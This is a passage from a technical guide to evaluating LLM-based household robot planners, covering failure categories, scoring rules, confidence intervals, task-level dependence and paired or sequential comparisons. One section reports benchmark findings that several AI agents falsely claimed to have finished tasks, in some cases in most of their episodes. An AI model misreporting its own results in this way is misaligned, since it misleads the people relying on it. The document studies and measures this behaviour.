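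The most informative design runs the planner's plans with both the real controller and a near-perfect one, then runs reference plans with the real controller. The reference plans' score is a rough upper limit for any planner on that robot. The ALFRED benchmark also allows a finer test, in which the simulator replays an expert's recorded actions up to a given subgoal and the agent then takes over. A baseline agent released with ALFRED completed none of the validation tasks in unseen rooms. On individual subgoals in those rooms, it scored 89% on heating but only 22% on going to an object and 21% on picking one up, all weighted by path length.

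### Which failures grow with length

Zhai and colleagues sorted the failed episodes of FLARE, the few-shot planner by Kim and colleagues, into errors of planning, navigation, perception and interaction, then split them by the length of the reference plan. For plans of up to seven steps, planning errors made up 38.9% of failures and interaction errors 35.2%. For longer plans, planning errors made up 68.7%. As they raised the length threshold from 5 to 15 steps, the share of planning errors among failures above it rose from around half to nearly all. They conclude that planning is now the main bottleneck for long tasks.

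Planning is probably the bottleneck for FLARE, but the evidence is limited. The episodes come from rooms that also occur in ALFRED's training set, where perception and navigation work best, so planning errors may make up a smaller share of failures in unfamiliar rooms. The figures are also shares of failures, not failure rates. If long tasks fail at the planning stage before the controller has much to do, the controller's weaknesses won't appear in the count. Zhai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the threshold and the share of planning errors, but if each group contains every task above its threshold, the groups overlap heavily and the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. LLM-Planner produces many correct plans but completes few tasks, so the bottleneck depends on the combination of planner and controller.

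"Planning error" is also a broad label. The most helpful part of Zhai and colleagues' own system was a short memory of objects seen and actions done, which raised success on validation tasks in unseen rooms from 24.73% to 40.19%. Without it, the system planned to wash lettuce it had already washed. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 failed household episodes from EmbodiedBench by hand and attributed 91 to memory. In 35 the model forgot a visual detail, in 31 it didn't record what a failed action had revealed, in 18 it overlooked a change in the room, and in 7 it didn't apply earlier experience. Liang and colleagues were developing a memory benchmark, and another team might have classed some of these episodes as planning or perception errors. A tester can guard against this by defining the categories first and having two people label the same episodes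 separately.

### Three planners in seven household tasks

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these measures. It uses the Habitat simulator and seven tasks that span several rooms: fetching water, preparing packages, collecting books, sorting groceries, setting a table for guests, delivering a meal and cleaning up. To deliver the meal, the robot has to heat bread, take it to a bedroom desk, put a water bottle and a clean hand towel next to it, and turn off the living-room lights.

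The three planners all run on GPT-5.6 Luna and share twelve ready-made skills, so the controller is the same throughout.

- ReAct chooses one skill at a time and, in this version, also receives images.
- VLM-TAMP has the model propose intermediate goals, which a conventional planning program with hand-written rules turns into skills.
- Tru-POMDP has the model list weighted guesses about the goal and about where unseen objects are. It revises the guesses after each action and searches for the best next step.

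Muriki and colleagues varied the house and the robot's initial memory of it, which could be accurate, incomplete or outdated. The house could be unchanged, offer an acceptable substitute for the target object, lack the object altogether, hide it in a closed container, or include distracting objects. This gave 90 combinations of task, memory and house. Each planner attempted every combination five times, for a total of 1,350 episodes across all planners.

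| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 45.3% | 32% | 33% |
| Completion (share of conditions met) | 71.7% | 51% | 56% |
| Weighted completion, accurate memory | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Weighted completion, incomplete memory | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Weighted completion, outdated memory | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The simplest planner did best. In the weighted rows, completion is multiplied by the ratio of a person's action count to the agent's. ReAct's success falls from 45% to 37% when weighted the same way, so its successful episodes were fairly efficient.

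ReAct did best with accurate memory, as expected, but the other two, oddly, did best with outdated memory. Muriki and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between memory and observation may prompt useful exploration, but say their data can't confirm it. The combined score makes this harder to check because it doesn't show whether outdated memory led to more conditions met or fewer wasted actions. Differences of a few points may also be chance, since the five repeats of a combination are not independent tests.

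Hiding the object lowered weighted completion for all three planners, with a drop of 18.8 points for ReAct. Removing the object lowered ReAct's weighted completion by 14.0 points. VLM-TAMP's rose by 13.1 points when the house contained distracting objects and by 9.9 points when it contained substitutes. It is unclear why clutter would help. Not every change applies to every task, so if the unchanged house was tested on a different mix of tasks, that difference may explain part of the improvement.

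Muriki and colleagues then labelled what went wrong by applying fixed rules to the execution records. The percentages below are shares of each planner's 450 episodes, and one episode can have several labels.

| Failure | What happened | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object not placed | found the object but never delivered it | 12.9% | 34.9% | 30.4% |
| Missing action | skipped a required action, such as heating | 20.4% | 32.7% | 24.4% |
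| Incorrect placement | put an object in the wrong place | 29.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Object not found | never found a required object | 10.9% | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Insufficient planning | got stuck or made no progress | 0.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| No hypotheses | produced no usable guess about the goal and stopped before acting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Wrong object | used a distractor | 0.9% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
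| Wrong order | did a required step too late | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Failure to stop | kept trying after evidence that it should give up | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The planners hardly ever put steps in the wrong order, the mistake most people would associate with long-horizon planning. They mostly left things out or put them in the wrong place. The table shows that Tru-POMDP stopped before doing anything in about 80 of its 450 episodes and completed about 40% of the rest, not far behind ReAct. Those 80 still count as failures, but fixing them means changing how the system generates its guesses, not how it plans over many steps. VLM-TAMP sometimes ran out of planned skills and stopped with parts of the task undone, because finishing its intermediate goals didn't always trigger a check of the overall goal.

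The study also labels wasted effort in both successful and failed episodes. ReAct tried an action without its precondition, such as picking up an object before going to it, in 46.0% of episodes, compared with 13.8% for VLM-TAMP and 23.1% for Tru-POMDP. ReAct still had the highest success rate, so it must have repaired many of these mistakes. This is why a formula like pᴺ predicts so poorly. Tru-POMDP took unnecessary actions in 52.4% of episodes and repeated itself in 41.1%, while ReAct repeated itself in 2.4%.

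The study used only seven tasks, one language model and adapted versions of the planners, so it can't show which approach is best in general. It also leaves out failed grasps and other control errors. Its method of labelling failures is easy to reuse, though.

### Rules to fix before the first episode

Some episodes end in ways that a success formula doesn't cover. If the tester decides how to score them after seeing the results, the decision can unintentionally favour one agent.

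A tester should first record which limit ended each episode, because a failure for lack of rounds is weak evidence about whether the agent could have finished. Huang and colleagues end an ALFRED episode after eight rounds of code, 120 simulator steps or 320,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), whichever comes first. In one text-based science task, a DeepSeek model used up its rounds with 89 simulator steps left. For long tasks, the limit should also grow with the length of the reference plan. If every task gets 30 steps, one that needs 25 leaves almost no room for repairing a mistake.

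Timeouts need a separate scoring rule. Muriki and colleagues score a timed-out episode on the latest recorded state, so it earns partial credit, whereas other benchmarks give it zero.

Huang and colleagues count every assigned episode and treat those that end in an unrecovered error as failures, including two where the model's provider caused the error. Dropping crashed runs would be worse, because the average would then exclude the worst episodes of an agent that writes faulty code. A reasonable compromise is to rerun episodes interrupted by provider outages a fixed number of times and count all other crashes as failures.

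Some goals are impossible, by design or by accident. When Muriki and colleagues removed an object, they dropped the conditions that needed it and scored the rest. They wanted the agent to search sensible places, report the missing object and finish what it could, but the completion score doesn't count the report, so a tester who cares about reporting has to make it a condition. To catch accidentally impossible tasks, someone should complete each variant once by hand, which also gives the reference length.

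Finally, agents are often wrong about whether they have finished. In two episodes that Huang and colleagues describe, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model told the robot to sit on a couch, reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that it was not. The success score rightly ignores such claims, but a household robot that wrongly reports a job done is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous.

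Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, therefore score reaching the goal separately from also reporting it correctly. Their benchmark, VIGIL, requires the agent to end each episode with a report, and gives it no signal about whether its actions worked. An episode's W is 1 if the goal holds at the end, and its B is 1 only if the report is also correct. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had nearly the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal and carried on until its budget ran out. A small gap between W and B doesn't alone show that reports are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 4.1 points, but it made false reports in 69.9% of episodes and reached the goal in only 25.2%. On the longer VIGIL tasks the gap shrank for most models because they seldom reached the goal.

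*CodeActionBench* (2026) gives comparable figures for agents that control a robot arm by writing code. OpenAI's Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Anthropic's Opus did so in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the software around it. The benchmark also separates wrong claims from missing ones, because an agent that runs out of budget has no chance to judge whether it succeeded. A tester can do the same without extra runs by logging three things for each episode: the final state, any claim the agent made, and the reason the episode ended.

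## Working out how much a small test set can show

A test produces a count, such as 7 successes in 10 episodes, but the tester usually wants to know how often the agent would succeed across all tasks of that kind. A planner that succeeds half the time will complete 7 or more of 10 episodes in 17% of tests, and one that succeeds 90% of the time will complete 7 or fewer in 7% of tests. A score of 7 out of 10 could therefore plausibly come from an agent too unreliable to use in a kitchen or from a fairly good one.

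### From a count to an interval

Suppose every episode has the same chance p of success and no episode affects another. The chance of exactly k successes in n episodes is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k episodes succeed. This is the binomial model. The tester knows k and n and has to work back to a range of plausible values for p.

The formula in most textbooks takes the observed rate p̂ = k/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 10 successes in 10 it gives a range of 100% to 100%, as if ten episodes could prove an agent perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the expected scatter from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which

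|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends:

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)).

For 7 successes out of 10, 2np̂ is 14, z² is 3.84 and 4np̂(1 − p̂) is 8.4. The numerator is 17.84 ± 6.86 and the denominator is 27.68, so the interval runs from 40% to 89%.

The table gives the interval for an observed rate of about 70% at sizes that occur in planner tests.

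| Episodes | A test of this size | Successes | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a quick trial of one task | 7 | 40% to 89% | 50 |
| 50 | one subset of EmbodiedBench | 35 | 56% to 81% | 25 |
| 134 | ALFWorld's unseen games | 94 | 62% to 77% | 15 |
| 300 | all of EB-ALFRED | 210 | 65% to 75% | 10 |
| 1,529 | ALFRED's unseen test set | 1,070 | 68% to 72% | 5 |

Estimating a success rate more precisely takes many more trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of research on robot hands, calculates the number needed in the worst case, when the true rate is near 50%. An interval of plus or minus 20 percentage points takes 21 trials, 15 points takes 39, 10 points takes 93 and 5 points takes 381.

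### When to use the exact interval

The Wilson interval is approximate, and its coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, averages close to 95% but can fall well below that when the test is small and the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 98.3% will fail at least once in 16% of ten-episode tests. Even with only one failure, the interval's upper end is 98.2%, so the interval misses the true rate in 16% of tests instead of 5%.

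The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would. People call it exact because it uses the binomial formula directly. It is wider than the Wilson interval. For 7 successes in 10 episodes, it runs from 35% to 93%, compared with 40% to 89% for Wilson. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when nearly all or nearly none of a small set of episodes succeed, and whenever overstating the agent's reliability could hurt someone.

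If an agent completes 10 of 10 tasks, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is the value of p for which p¹⁰ = 0.025, which is 69%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still complete all ten in 11% of tests, and one with a rate of 93% would do so about half the time. Ten straight successes are therefore enough to rule out a poor agent, but not to tell a decent agent from an excellent one.

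### A 35-fold gain that rests on one task

Small counts are especially misleading in ratios. Shi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *World-aware Planning Narratives Enhance Large Vision-Language Model Planner*, used a large model to rewrite ALFRED's instructions with more detail about how objects look, where they are and what they are for, then trained smaller models on the result. This isn't a few-shot planner, since the training used 80,875 pairs made from 16,145 recordings. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, scored 70% on the long-horizon subset of EB-ALFRED. The model had scored 2% before this training, in EmbodiedBench's original setting, so the training appears to have produced a 35-fold gain.

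The subset has 50 tasks, so each is worth two points, and every subset score in the paper's results is an even number. The trained model therefore completed 35 tasks and the untrained model completed 1, a 35-fold gain. The gain would have been 17.5-fold if the untrained model had completed one more task, and undefined if it had completed none.

Both cases occur in the paper. Shi and colleagues tested their own models in a setting where the agent gets no signal about whether an action worked. The untrained Qwen model completed none of the 50 tasks in that setting. InternVL3-8B, the other model they trained, completed two before training and also reached 35 afterwards.

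The Wilson interval for 1 of 50 is 0.4% to 10.5%, and for 35 of 50 it is 56% to 81%. Dividing the ends of these ranges puts the gain anywhere from about 5-fold to more than 200-fold. The gain in percentage points is much more certain, because the two intervals are far apart. The paper's abstract uses points, reporting an increase of 70 over the model that completed nothing.

Fifty tasks are enough to show that training on ALFRED helped a great deal, but not which part of the training was responsible. A basic version of the training brought the Qwen model to 27 of 50. The rewritten instructions raised this to 32, and training in stages of increasing difficulty raised it to 35. InternVL3 completed 33, 31 and 35 with the same three versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 37 in the setting Shi and colleagues used for their own models, two more than their best. Their claim to beat Claude by a significant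 margin on long tasks is true only of its 52% in the original setting.

### Ten attempts at one task are not ten tasks

All of these intervals depend on the episodes being independent. Fifty different tasks are reasonably close to independent, but fifty attempts at five tasks are not. If a planner tries to microwave a potato without first taking it out of the fridge, it will probably fail in the same way on every attempt at that task.

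*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compares two learned motor policies that fold a T-shirt. Each policy ran five times from each of five starting positions. The success rates were 72% and 80%, but both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. The choice of starting positions would have affected the measured success rate far more than the choice of policy.

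The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation ρ between the results of two episodes of the same task. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if repeats always agree. Take m episodes of one task, each with variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of their total is the m individual variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

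If the episodes were independent, the variance would be only mv. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would give the same amount of information.

For the first shirt-folding policy, the published counts put ρ somewhere between about 0.6 and 0.75. The design effect is then 3.3 to 4, so the 25 runs carry about as much information as six to eight independent ones. (Five starting positions give only a rough estimate of ρ.)

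In the Habitat study by Muriki and colleagues, each planner's 450 episodes come from seven tasks, or about 64 per task. Muriki and colleagues don't report the correlation ρ between episodes of the same task. At an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 63.3 × 0.2 = 13.7, and the 450 episodes give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The best planner's success rate was 45.3%. The interval around that rate is 41% to 50% if all 450 episodes are treated as independent, and 30% to 62% with an effective sample of 33.

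A ρ of 0.2 isn't extreme. With an average success rate of 50%, it means the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 22 points. Planners' success rates often vary more than that, as their uneven ALFWorld scores across task types suggest. At ρ = 0.5, the 450 episodes would give about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Running more repeats of each task would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 7 / 0.2 = 35 for the Habitat tasks. The 450 episodes run on those seven tasks are already equivalent to about 33 independent episodes, and a million would be equivalent to about 35.

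The same problem arises when a robot does several jobs in a row without anyone resetting the room. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a simulated factory test where a badly placed part can get in the way of later jobs, so they treat the whole run as the unit of analysis. A household test in which the agent cooks, serves and cleans up in the same kitchen should also be analysed by whole runs.

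### Variation between runs and variation between tasks

A success rate can change for two reasons when someone repeats a test. If the tasks stay the same, it changes because the language model samples its words at random or the simulator's physics differs slightly. If the tester draws new tasks, it also changes because some tasks are easier than others. With T tasks and m episodes of each, the variance of the average success rate is

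v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / T.

Adding tasks shrinks every term, but adding repeats shrinks only the term divided by m. The table compares ways of dividing 450 episodes between tasks and repeats when ρ = 0.2.

| Tasks | Episodes per task | Effective sample size | Interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 64 | 33 | ± 16 points |
| 45 | 10 | 161 | ± 8 points |
| 90 | 5 | 250 | ± 6 points |
| 450 | 1 | 450 | ± 5 points |

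A fixed number of episodes therefore gives the best evidence about unseen tasks when each episode uses a different task. A few repeats on some of the tasks are still useful, because without them the tester can't estimate ρ or notice that an agent behaves erratically. Writing and checking a new task also takes more work than rerunning an old one, which is probably the main reason so many tests have few tasks.

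Published error margins often cover only the variation between runs. *AgentSpec* reports the average of three runs for each agent on its courier benchmark, DeliveryBench. The standard deviation given for HLSM on ALFRED likewise covers only repeated runs on the same validation tasks. These figures help show whether a result would recur on the same benchmark, but they don't measure how much it would vary on other tasks. If neither the agent nor the simulator had any randomness, the error margin would be zero even for a test with one task.

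Many repeats make sense when the claim is about a particular task, such as whether a robot can be trusted to load one family's dishwasher. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each policy ten times on each of the 120 table-top tasks in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark for motor policies. They warn that ten runs leave a single task's success rate uncertain by about 30 points either way near 50% and 19 points near 90%. (The textbook formula again gives an impossible upper limit, here 109%. The Wilson interval for 9 successes in 10 runs is 60% to 98%.) For claims about individual tasks, or differences smaller than 10 points, they recommend at least 100 runs per task, which narrows the margins to about 10 and 6 points.

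That advice would be a poor way to make the benchmark-wide average more precise. If ρ is 0.3, ten episodes of each of the 120 tasks give about as much information as 324 independent episodes. Running a hundred of each would raise that only to about 391.

### Resampling whole tasks

The design effect needs a value for ρ and works best when every task has the same number of episodes. A more flexible method is to bootstrap the results, resampling whole tasks at a time.

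1. Group the episodes by task.
2. Draw tasks at random until there are as many as in the original test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will turn up twice and others not at all. Keep all the episodes of every task drawn.
3. Calculate the success rate of this new set.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, sort the success rates and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

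If an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each, always completing six of them and never the other four, it scores 60 of 100. Treating the episodes as independent gives an interval of 50% to 69%. Resampling whole tasks gives 30% to 90%, which fairly describes the uncertainty left by six passes and four fails. Resampling the 100 episodes one at a time would give the narrow interval again, because it ignores which episodes belong to the same task.

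The unit to resample depends on the claim. ALFRED's unseen test set has about three instructions for each set-up. If the correlation ρ between their results were 0.5, the 1,529 episodes would be equivalent to about 765 independent ones, and the 5-point interval in the first table would widen to more than 6 points. The evidence for a claim about unfamiliar rooms is weaker still, because the test set has only eight rooms. Even a correlation of 0.02 between episodes in the same room would reduce the equivalent number of independent episodes to about 320, so the tester should resample rooms for that claim.

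The method is unreliable when there are very few groups. Samples drawn from seven tasks can contain only those seven, so they tend to understate how much an eighth could differ. Lee and colleagues point out that statistical corrections for dependence can also be unreliable with few runs. With a handful of tasks, it is more honest to report each task's result and make no claim about tasks in general.

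Resampling also works for goal-condition success and other partial scores, which the binomial model doesn't cover.

### Lower bounds on success in a new setting

Someone deciding whether to use a robot usually cares only about the bottom end of the range. A one-sided lower bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at that end, so it is a little higher than the bottom of a two-sided interval. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is 74%, compared with 69% for the two-sided interval. An agent needs 29 successes in a row to support a claim of at least 90% success, and 59 to support a claim of at least 95%.

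Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues used such bounds in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) to test a learned motor policy outside its training conditions. The robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. With other objects present, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, giving a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object present, it succeeded in 4 of 50, giving a lower bound of 3.5%. A user who needed a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy in the first setting, with a 5% risk of being misled, but would have to reject it in the second.

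The randomised bound is slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson's because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. Two people with the same data can therefore get slightly different bounds. For 38 successes in 50 trials, Clopper-Pearson gives a lower bound of 64.0%, which is so close to the randomised bound that planner tests of that size lose almost no precision by using it.

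Vincent and colleagues also checked that the bounds work. They changed the colour of objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks, measured the true success rate with 1,000 attempts, then calculated 100 bounds from 40 attempts each. The bound was below the true rate in 90 to 97 of the 100 cases, depending on the task. The plain success rate from 40 attempts was too high about half the time, as expected of an average. The colour changes seriously harmed performance in two tasks and had little effect in the other three, and it would have been hard to predict which.

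For partial scores, one can put a limit on the whole distribution. In the simplest version, with 95% confidence, the true share of episodes at or below any given score is no more than the observed share plus √(−ln 0.05 / (2n)), where n is the number of episodes tested. With 50 episodes, this adds 17 percentage points, so if 10% of them met half their goal conditions or fewer, the true share could be as high as 27%.

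These guarantees depend on the attempts being independent draws from one fixed range of situations. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of attempts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins. Continuing until the results look good breaks the assumption, and so does testing while the evening light fades. After Kress-Gazit and colleagues reorganised their laboratory, a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions failed all eight runs from the same positions.

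Hand-picked tasks break the assumption more thoroughly. If a researcher writes 50 kitchen tasks that seem interesting, the 50 are not a sample from any definite range, so no formula can turn 38 successes into a bound on "kitchen tasks". At most, the lower bound describes how the agent would do on other tasks the same person might have written. Testers can avoid this problem by defining the range first and then drawing tasks from it at random. The invented kitchen with five objects and four receptacles allows 370 three-object tasks with at least one held-out pair. If a tester draws 50 of those at random and the planner completes 38, the tester can reasonably claim at least 64% success across the 370. The claim doesn't extend to a kitchen with a dishwasher, or to instructions someone else phrased.

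### How many trials researchers run

Abuelsamen's survey gives the most systematic count of trials, although it covers motor policies. Of 113 papers on robot hands, 70 report how many trials their results come from. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10, the first row of the interval table. Nineteen of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments do not report how many trials they ran. Forty papers report tests on unseen objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer.

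Abuelsamen applies the reasoning from the Habitat example to objects instead of tasks. Twenty new objects with five trials each make 100 trials, but the uncertainty about new objects in general is still about 20 points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 93 objects, and only seven of the papers test that many.

Planner tests use simulation, where episodes are easier to run, so they can include more episodes, but the number of distinct tasks is often still small. Verma and colleagues used only 60 of ALFWorld's unseen games for their more expensive models. In the seven-task ALFRED test in *AgentSpec*, each task accounts for 14 percentage points of the average. An agent that completed five of the seven would have a Wilson interval of 36% to 92%, and running each task many times would not increase the number of household chores sampled.

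Long tasks usually make up the smallest share of a test set, so it is risky to read a trend from a plot of success against task length. Yang, Dagli and colleagues found that the best policy they tested succeeded about 20% of the time on tasks with seven steps and never on slightly shorter or longer ones. Most of the seven-step episodes came from a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, in which the steps are nearly identical and hardly depend on each other. The researchers warn that the spike reflects that task and not better long-horizon reasoning. A tester can prevent this misreading by showing the numbers of distinct tasks and episodes beside every point on the plot.

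## Comparing two agents

Most papers claim that their agent, B, is better than an existing agent, A. Testing that claim takes more episodes than estimating either agent's success rate. If each rate is uncertain by 10 points either way, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14. Abuelsamen therefore warns that two such rates can't show whether a 10-point gap is real.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

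Before running a comparison, the tester fixes two risks. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the agents are equally good, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and the usual target is 80%. If each agent runs on its own independent episodes, the number needed per agent is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²,

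where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, 0.84 to 80% power, and p_A and p_B are the true success rates. For 50% against 60% this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388. Telling these two agents apart therefore takes about 390 episodes each, or 780 in all. The gap is squared in the formula, so a 20-point gap needs only about 90 episodes per agent, while a 5-point gap needs about 1,560.

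Few planner tests are that large. The table shows how often a test of a given size would detect a true difference between success rates of 50% and 60%.

| Episodes per agent | A test of this size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | one subset of EmbodiedBench | 17% |
| 134 | ALFWorld's unseen games | 38% |
| 300 | all of EB-ALFRED | 69% |

A test with too few episodes also exaggerates the differences it detects. With 50 episodes per agent, an observed gap must be at least about 20 points to count as significant, so if the true gap is 10 points, any significant result will show about twice that or more.

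Kress-Gazit and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a probability. One of their pancake-flipping policies succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. Assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, they estimate an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With ten times as many runs at the same rates, that chance would be close to zero, so a paper should report the counts along with the percentages.

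### Running both agents on the same tasks

Some tasks are easier than others, so an agent that happens to get more of the easy ones will look better than it is. Running both agents on the same instances removes this source of error. For a few-shot planner, the instruction, the room, the starting state and the example pool should all match.

Only instances that one agent completes and the other fails help decide which agent is better. These are gains if only B completed them and losses if only A did. If the agents are equally good, each such instance is as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the gains and losses did.

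He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, provide a good example from learned motor policies. They trained a specialist policy on situations in which their original policy seemed likely to fail, then added a program that hands over to the specialist in risky scenes. On 1,000 shared episodes of RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the failure rate fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. There were 19 gains and 8 losses, so

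p = 2 × [C(27, 0) + C(27, 1) + … + C(27, 8)] / 2²⁷ = 0.052.

The p-value is just above 0.05. If one loss had been a gain, it would have been 0.019, and if one gain had been a loss, it would have been 0.122, so it makes little sense to treat 0.05 as a sharp cutoff. If the two systems had run on separate sets of 1,000 episodes with the same success rates, p would have been about 0.48. Pairing gives a much lower p-value because the systems had the same outcome on 973 episodes. The calculation treats the episodes as independent, although they come from only 50 tasks.

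How much pairing saves depends on the discordance rate d, the share of instances on which the agents differ. For a true gap of δ, Abuelsamen's survey gives the number of paired instances as

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ².

For 50% against 60%, the results are:

| Discordance rate | Instances needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 390 |
| 30% | 233 |
| 20% | 155 |

If the two agents disagree on 50% of instances, their results are unrelated and pairing doesn't reduce the number of instances needed. Abuelsamen assumes 30% disagreement but notes that papers on robot hands don't report the figure. A tester can estimate it from a small pilot. Running agent A twice on the same instances also helps, because a language model that samples its words at random will get different results on some of them, and that part of the disagreement is noise.

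If each agent attempts every instance several times, the tester can average each agent's attempts on an instance, take the difference between the agents, and bootstrap the differences across instances. One study did this on LIBERO, running each system three times from each of 2,000 starting states. Its system failed 0.47 points less often than the original policy, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.82. The study also included a stricter baseline, which used the same switching program with a specialist trained on randomly chosen data. The improvement over that baseline was 0.28 points, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.67, so the LIBERO results don't show that choosing risky situations for the specialist's training data helped.

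### Stopping a comparison early

A tester who checks the p-value as results come in, and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, has much more than a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that two equally good agents differ. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance is about 14%. A sequential test uses a stricter stopping rule, which keeps the total chance at 5% however often the tester looks.

STEP, which David Snyder and other co-authors introduced in 2025, is a sequential test for results that are either success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the approach to graded scores such as goal-condition success. Their test, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that B will beat A. The tester starts with X = 1 and updates it after each pair of episodes:

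new X = X × [1 + ξ × (r_B − r_A)].

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the stake, also between 0 and 1, which the tester has to set before seeing the pair's result. If B is no better than A, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare B better as soon as X reaches 20. (The paper's theorem states this guarantee the wrong way round, as the probability that B is no better once the test has declared it better. The argument behind it supports only the version given here.)

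Being able to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. If the stake is always 0.5, a gain multiplies X by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The 19 gains and 8 losses on RoboTwin would then leave X at 8.7, well short of 20, although a one-sided McNemar's test gives p = 0.026. X might still have reached 20 earlier if most of the gains had come first.

To measure the savings, Snyder and colleagues replayed results from an earlier study of motor policies that compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The table shows the total number of episodes each test used over five simulated tasks and five real ones.

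| Test | Score | Simulated | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of episodes | either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP | success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older general method | partial credit | 604 | 260 |

STEP saved 36% of the simulated episodes and 25% of the real ones, while N-SCORE saved 70% and 43%. WSR did about as well as N-SCORE here, so the extra saving over STEP came mostly from the graded scores.

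Graded scores also change what is being compared. On the real tasks of cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, STEP reached no decision within 50 runs per policy, but N-SCORE reached one after 29 and 36 runs, respectively. It showed that one policy got further on average, which doesn't mean that it finished more often. Putting away four plates out of five instead of three is useful progress for a planner's developers, but the task is still unfinished. The tester should choose in advance which score will decide the comparison.

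All these tests assume that each pair is a fresh draw from the same mix of tasks, so the tester has to shuffle the task list. If the short tasks run first, the test may stop before either agent has attempted a long one. The measured gap between the agents also tends to be too large when the test stops, and Abuelsamen points out that ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply. Testers need a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that remains valid whenever they stop.

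### Adding simulated runs to real ones

Real robots are slow to test and simulators are fast but inaccurate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim. The tester draws a large number of situations at random, rebuilds all of them in the simulator and runs a random few on the real robot as well. With M situations in total and n of them also run for real, the estimate of real success is

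average simulated result over all M + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a planner completes 70% of 1,000 simulated tasks. Forty of those tasks are also run in a real kitchen, and the planner completes 27 of them in simulation and 24 in reality. The correction is −7.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 62.5%.

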